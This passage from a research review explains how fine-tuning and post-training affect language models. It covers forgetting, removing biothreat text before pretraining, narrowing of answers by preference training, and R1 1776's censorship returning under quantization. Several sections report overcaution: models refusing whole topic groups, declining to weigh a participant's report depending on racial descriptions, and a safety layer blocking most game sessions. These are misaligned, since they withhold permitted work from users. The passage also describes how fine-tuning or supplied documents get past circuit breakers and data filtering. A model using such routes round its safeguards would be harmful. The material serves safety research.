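where the overlap measures how similarly the model represents the names internally. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes it towards placing Milan in Greece. In a further test with 10,000 places and four degrees of resemblance, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) mentions a finding that fits this picture: after learning new facts, models become more likely to give the new answers even in irrelevant contexts.

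Interference explains the results for invented places well, but that experiment used only one kind of question. It explains less clearly why learning where one place is would worsen an answer about who founded something else, as in the earlier study. Both mechanisms may operate.

The mathematical account also predicts that a model will first lose the facts it holds least firmly, which would make fine-tuning especially bad for rare facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested only firmly held facts in their main experiments. The figures from Gekhman and colleagues don't support the prediction. Training only on unknown facts reduced accuracy on maybe-known questions from 52.9% to 36.6%, a smaller proportional loss than on highly known questions.

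There is a fairly effective remedy. In self-distillation, the developer first fine-tunes the model briefly on known facts and keeps a frozen copy. Training on the new facts then minimises

loss = error on the new examples + λ × distance from the copy's output probabilities,

where λ sets how strongly the copy holds the model back. This cut the loss on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. Updating only the model's attention layers, the parts that pass information between tokens, also protected the old facts, but then the model learned just 1% of the new ones. On 15,000 examples of ordinary instructions and answers, the fall from the peak was 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning and 1.7 with self-distillation.

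A developer could therefore teach a model the village's name without much damage to its other knowledge. Both studies used short direct questions, so neither tested whether a model would then mention the name in a history of the dam. They also don't show that the lost facts were erased. Kaplan and colleagues think fine-tuning may damage recall and leave the stored fact intact, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives new facts in post-training as one possible reason models fail to state facts they have encoded. Teaching a model a missing fact could therefore make it omit others that it still stores.

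The effect of additional training also depends on what the new text contains. For example, training on failed reactions improved a chemistry model's predictions, while training on scripted Chinese news made Llama 2's answers more favourable to the government.

### Facts a model recalls only sometimes

Fine-tuning can improve a model's recall of facts it has already learned. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model did better after training on facts it got right only some of the time ("maybe known") than after training on facts it always got right ("highly known"), though they had expected the opposite. Accuracy on maybe-known test questions was 69.9% after training on maybe-known facts and 60.1% after training on highly known ones. Accuracy on highly known questions was about the same either way. The test facts did not appear in the training set, so the model seems to have become better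 at using what it had already learned.

Training a model to admit ignorance can have the opposite effect. In a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, the researchers replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". At the early peak, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0% right.

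The model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, which is only 36.3% of all questions. It gave far fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so some facts that it could have stated became omissions. That may be worthwhile for a medical assistant, where a wrong answer can be worse than none. A score based only on the questions a model answers doesn't show the lost correct answers.

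### Text that developers remove on purpose

Some developers remove text about dangerous subjects before pretraining so that a model never learns about them. This omission is deliberate, so developers need to know how well it survives later training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on a full corpus and some without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, removing 8.4% of the main corpus. A milder filter used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining. All the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

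The filtered models scored at about chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to rate each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better in ordinary multiple choice, where a model can use clues in the options. On an earlier version of that test, always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%. The researchers found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

The filtered models resisted relearning the removed knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. Safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps. One such method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo it, because the knowledge was still in the weights. The same articles did not restore any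 of the removed knowledge in the filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues used a harder test of learning than Kaplan and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Kaplan and colleagues easily taught a model 8,000 new facts, but they trained it on the same short questions over and over, and it only had to repeat the answers. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their model on scientific text for two passes and then asked it separate questions.

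The filtered models still answered questions on the removed subject well when the prompt included a relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for them to use such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied documents. Training on deliberately false text about the subject did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores.

These results also suggest that if a careless filter accidentally removes nearly everything about a subject, a modest amount of later training may not restore it, and giving the model documents about it may work much better. Keyword lists are careless filters. In the last stage of pretraining, the strict filter removed 9.4% of documents and the milder one 5.0%, so the classifier would have kept almost half of what the keyword list caught. General knowledge tests would probably not detect the loss of a few rare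 facts in those documents.

### Raters who prefer typical answers

Preference training can make a rare answer rarer even when it is as good as the common one. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that would rate highly. To keep the model from changing too much, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

goal = average reward − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model).

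The answers that best meet this goal have probabilities

P_new(answer) ∝ P_base(answer) × exp(reward / β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, added the assumption that raters like familiar text for its own sake. An answer's reward is then its true quality plus α × log P_base(answer), since the base model gives typical text a higher probability. Substituting this into the formula gives

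P_new(answer) ∝ P_base(answer)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β).

If raters have any preference for typical text, α is above 0 and so the power is above 1. Among answers of equal quality, the last factor cancels out, leaving only the power. With a power of 2, an 80/20 split becomes 0.64 to 0.04, or about 94/6. In the dam example, if the only two possible answers are one that mentions the village (5%) and one that doesn't (95%), the chance of getting the first falls to about 0.28%. A user would then need about 830 answers instead of 45 for a 90% chance of seeing the village mentioned. The effect is like sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.5, except that it is built into the model's weights, so the user can't switch it off.

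Raters can counteract this if they value the fuller account of the dam enough, but they may miss what a fluent answer leaves out, as the judge models in earlier tests often did.

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality.

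This is good evidence that the preference exists, but it isn't enough to calculate the power in the formula. The power also depends on β, and the researchers measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so raters may have had good reasons for some of these preferences.

Other evidence points to preference training. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-trained Olmo 3 models kept little more than a third of the base model's diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, preserved diversity, but direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced it. Afterwards, for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test, repeated answers all had the same meaning.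 *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* names post-training as a suspected cause of the narrowed output it found in book reviews and code. This narrowing can be useful in code, where the models more often wrote efficient programs.

Supervised fine-tuning can also do harm, though. According to the same paper on character names, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The choice of examples can also increase variety, as when Skobelev and colleagues made assistants' survey answers about as varied as people's.

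### How narrow the output really is

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the best-known claim of narrowing in model answers. It reports that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, their answers formed just two main clusters: time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had another model label each metaphor. The answers contained 37 different comparisons. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers and the weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. In a set of answers from the original researchers, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

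The critique replaces two clusters with one dominant answer and many rare ones, so someone who asks once will probably still get the dominant answer. Many of the rare answers came from models that offered several metaphors. When a model settled on one, it was the river 85.1% of the time.

A second criticism concerns how *Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity. It counted two answers as convergent if their embedding similarity was above 0.8, and its baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally score very low. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that responded to the same prompt with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can say how much of it is unusual.

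If a model's weights no longer contained rare answers, only more training could bring them back. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, which suggests that many rare answers are still available. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers and a probability for each. This method produced creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When asked directly for a US state, models kept naming places like California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a pretraining corpus.

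Users may get most of the method's benefit by asking for a list of answers without probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 78% with probabilities and 76% without in one prompt format, and 87% and 93% in another.

Even a perfect match with the corpus would still reproduce the corpus's own gaps.

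### Censorship removed by fine-tuning

Perplexity, an American search company, fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to remove its political censorship and called the result R1 1776. The company tested the model on a fixed set of questions and found no such censorship.

Rager and colleagues then ran their search for forbidden topics on a version with 70 billion parameters. They tested it at its original precision of 16 bits per weight and as a compressed copy with 8 bits per weight. Companies use this kind of compression, called quantization, to save memory and computing costs. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, including Taiwan, human rights and COVID-19, none of which the uncompressed model refused.

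When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the uncompressed model covered the protests and the crackdown in both its reasoning and its answer. The compressed copy produced no reasoning and returned an apology that it couldn't answer, as DeepSeek's own model does.

The problem also affected Perplexity's customers. An engineer at the company confirmed that its public service had been running the compressed version, although the developers had evaluated the uncompressed one. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

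Rager and colleagues did not establish why compression brought the refusals back, but one possible cause is rounding. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.503 and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.01, both values become 0.50 and the change is lost. Across billions of weights, rounding could erase enough of the fine-tuning for the old behaviour to return. Researchers could test this by compressing the censored and the uncensored model and checking how much of the difference between their weights survives.

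If this explanation is right, the fine-tuning only covered the censorship with small changes. That would fit a finding by Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, that fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" around a model's existing capabilities and seldom alters them. Because such changes are shallow, ordinary fine-tuning can also remove safeguards that a developer wanted to keep.

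The search counted refusals, so it can't show how complete the uncompressed model's answers were. The newer Qwen models refuse less than their predecessors but repeat the official account more often. A proper test of R1 1776 would therefore check both copies against a list of facts like the one used for Qwen3.

### Sources that models decline to judge

Post-training may also make models disregard information that a user supplies. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game in which a model must decide how far to trust another participant.

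One urn holds mostly red chips and another holds mostly blue ones. The model sees a chip from one urn and has to judge which urn it came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model has to estimate that figure.

Suppose 80% of the chips in the red urn are red, 80% of those in the blue urn are blue, and both urns are equally likely at first. If the participant is right 80% of the time, a report of a red chip should raise the probability of the red urn from 50% to 68%. If the model puts the participant's reliability at exactly 0.5, it treats a false report as just as likely as a true one, so the probability stays at 50%. The researchers count an estimate of 0.5 as the model declining to assess the source.

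The researchers changed only the description of the participant, such as "a Black male professor" or "a white elementary school girl". They tested ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 22 descriptions and 30 sessions for each. The table shows how often each of nine configurations declined to assess the source, as a percentage of sessions.

| Model and reasoning effort | Black-described source | White-described source |
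| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0 | 0 |

The widest gap, 46% versus 9%, comes from a single configuration. Terra declined white-described sources more often, and Opus never declined. In the tenth configuration, a safety layer blocked Claude Fable 5.1 from responding in 66% of sessions with a Black-described source and 41% of sessions with a white-described source.

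Luna's gap is easy to miss. When it did assess a source at high effort, it put the reliability of Black-described sources at 0.85 and of white-described ones at 0.81. An audit that looked only at those sessions would conclude that Luna slightly favours Black sources. Including the sessions in which it declined gives

0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69

for Black-described sources and 0.78 for white-described ones. A model that knows nothing about a stranger could reasonably answer 0.5 every time. That doesn't justify doing so five times as often for one description as for another.

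Arnold and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training that teaches models not to use race in their judgments. They think discarding the whole report is easier for a model than ignoring only the reporter's race. Luna's explanations give this some support. It wrote that it would not adjust a Black professor's reliability for race, gender or profession, and then chose 0.5. In English, 65% of its explanations for declining a source described as "Black" mentioned identity.

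The study tests only finished assistants, not the same models before post-training, so the role of post-training is an inference. Some of the results fit that inference poorly. The most common explanation for an estimate was that the model had no track record for the participant, and even irrelevant details such as being left-handed made models decline more often. Luna declined "Indigenous" participants 67% of the time, yet only 3% of those explanations mentioned identity. The differences between models also show that post-training doesn't have to produce this gap. Researchers could test its role directly by playing the same game with the base and post-trained versions of an open model such as Olmo 3.

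Simple instructions made things worse. When the researchers warned Luna at low effort that the reports were not always accurate, it declined 72% of sources described as Black, up from 34%, and 37% of those described as white, up from 13%. When they told it to treat the description as irrelevant, it declined 63% to 93% of every group, including participants with no description.

Feedback worked better. In a longer version of the game, the researchers scored the model's estimates over twelve rounds and revealed after each one whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, trust in participants described as Black and those described as white differed by less than 0.02 in four of the five configurations. Outside a game, a model usually judges a stranger's account only once and is never told whether it was true.
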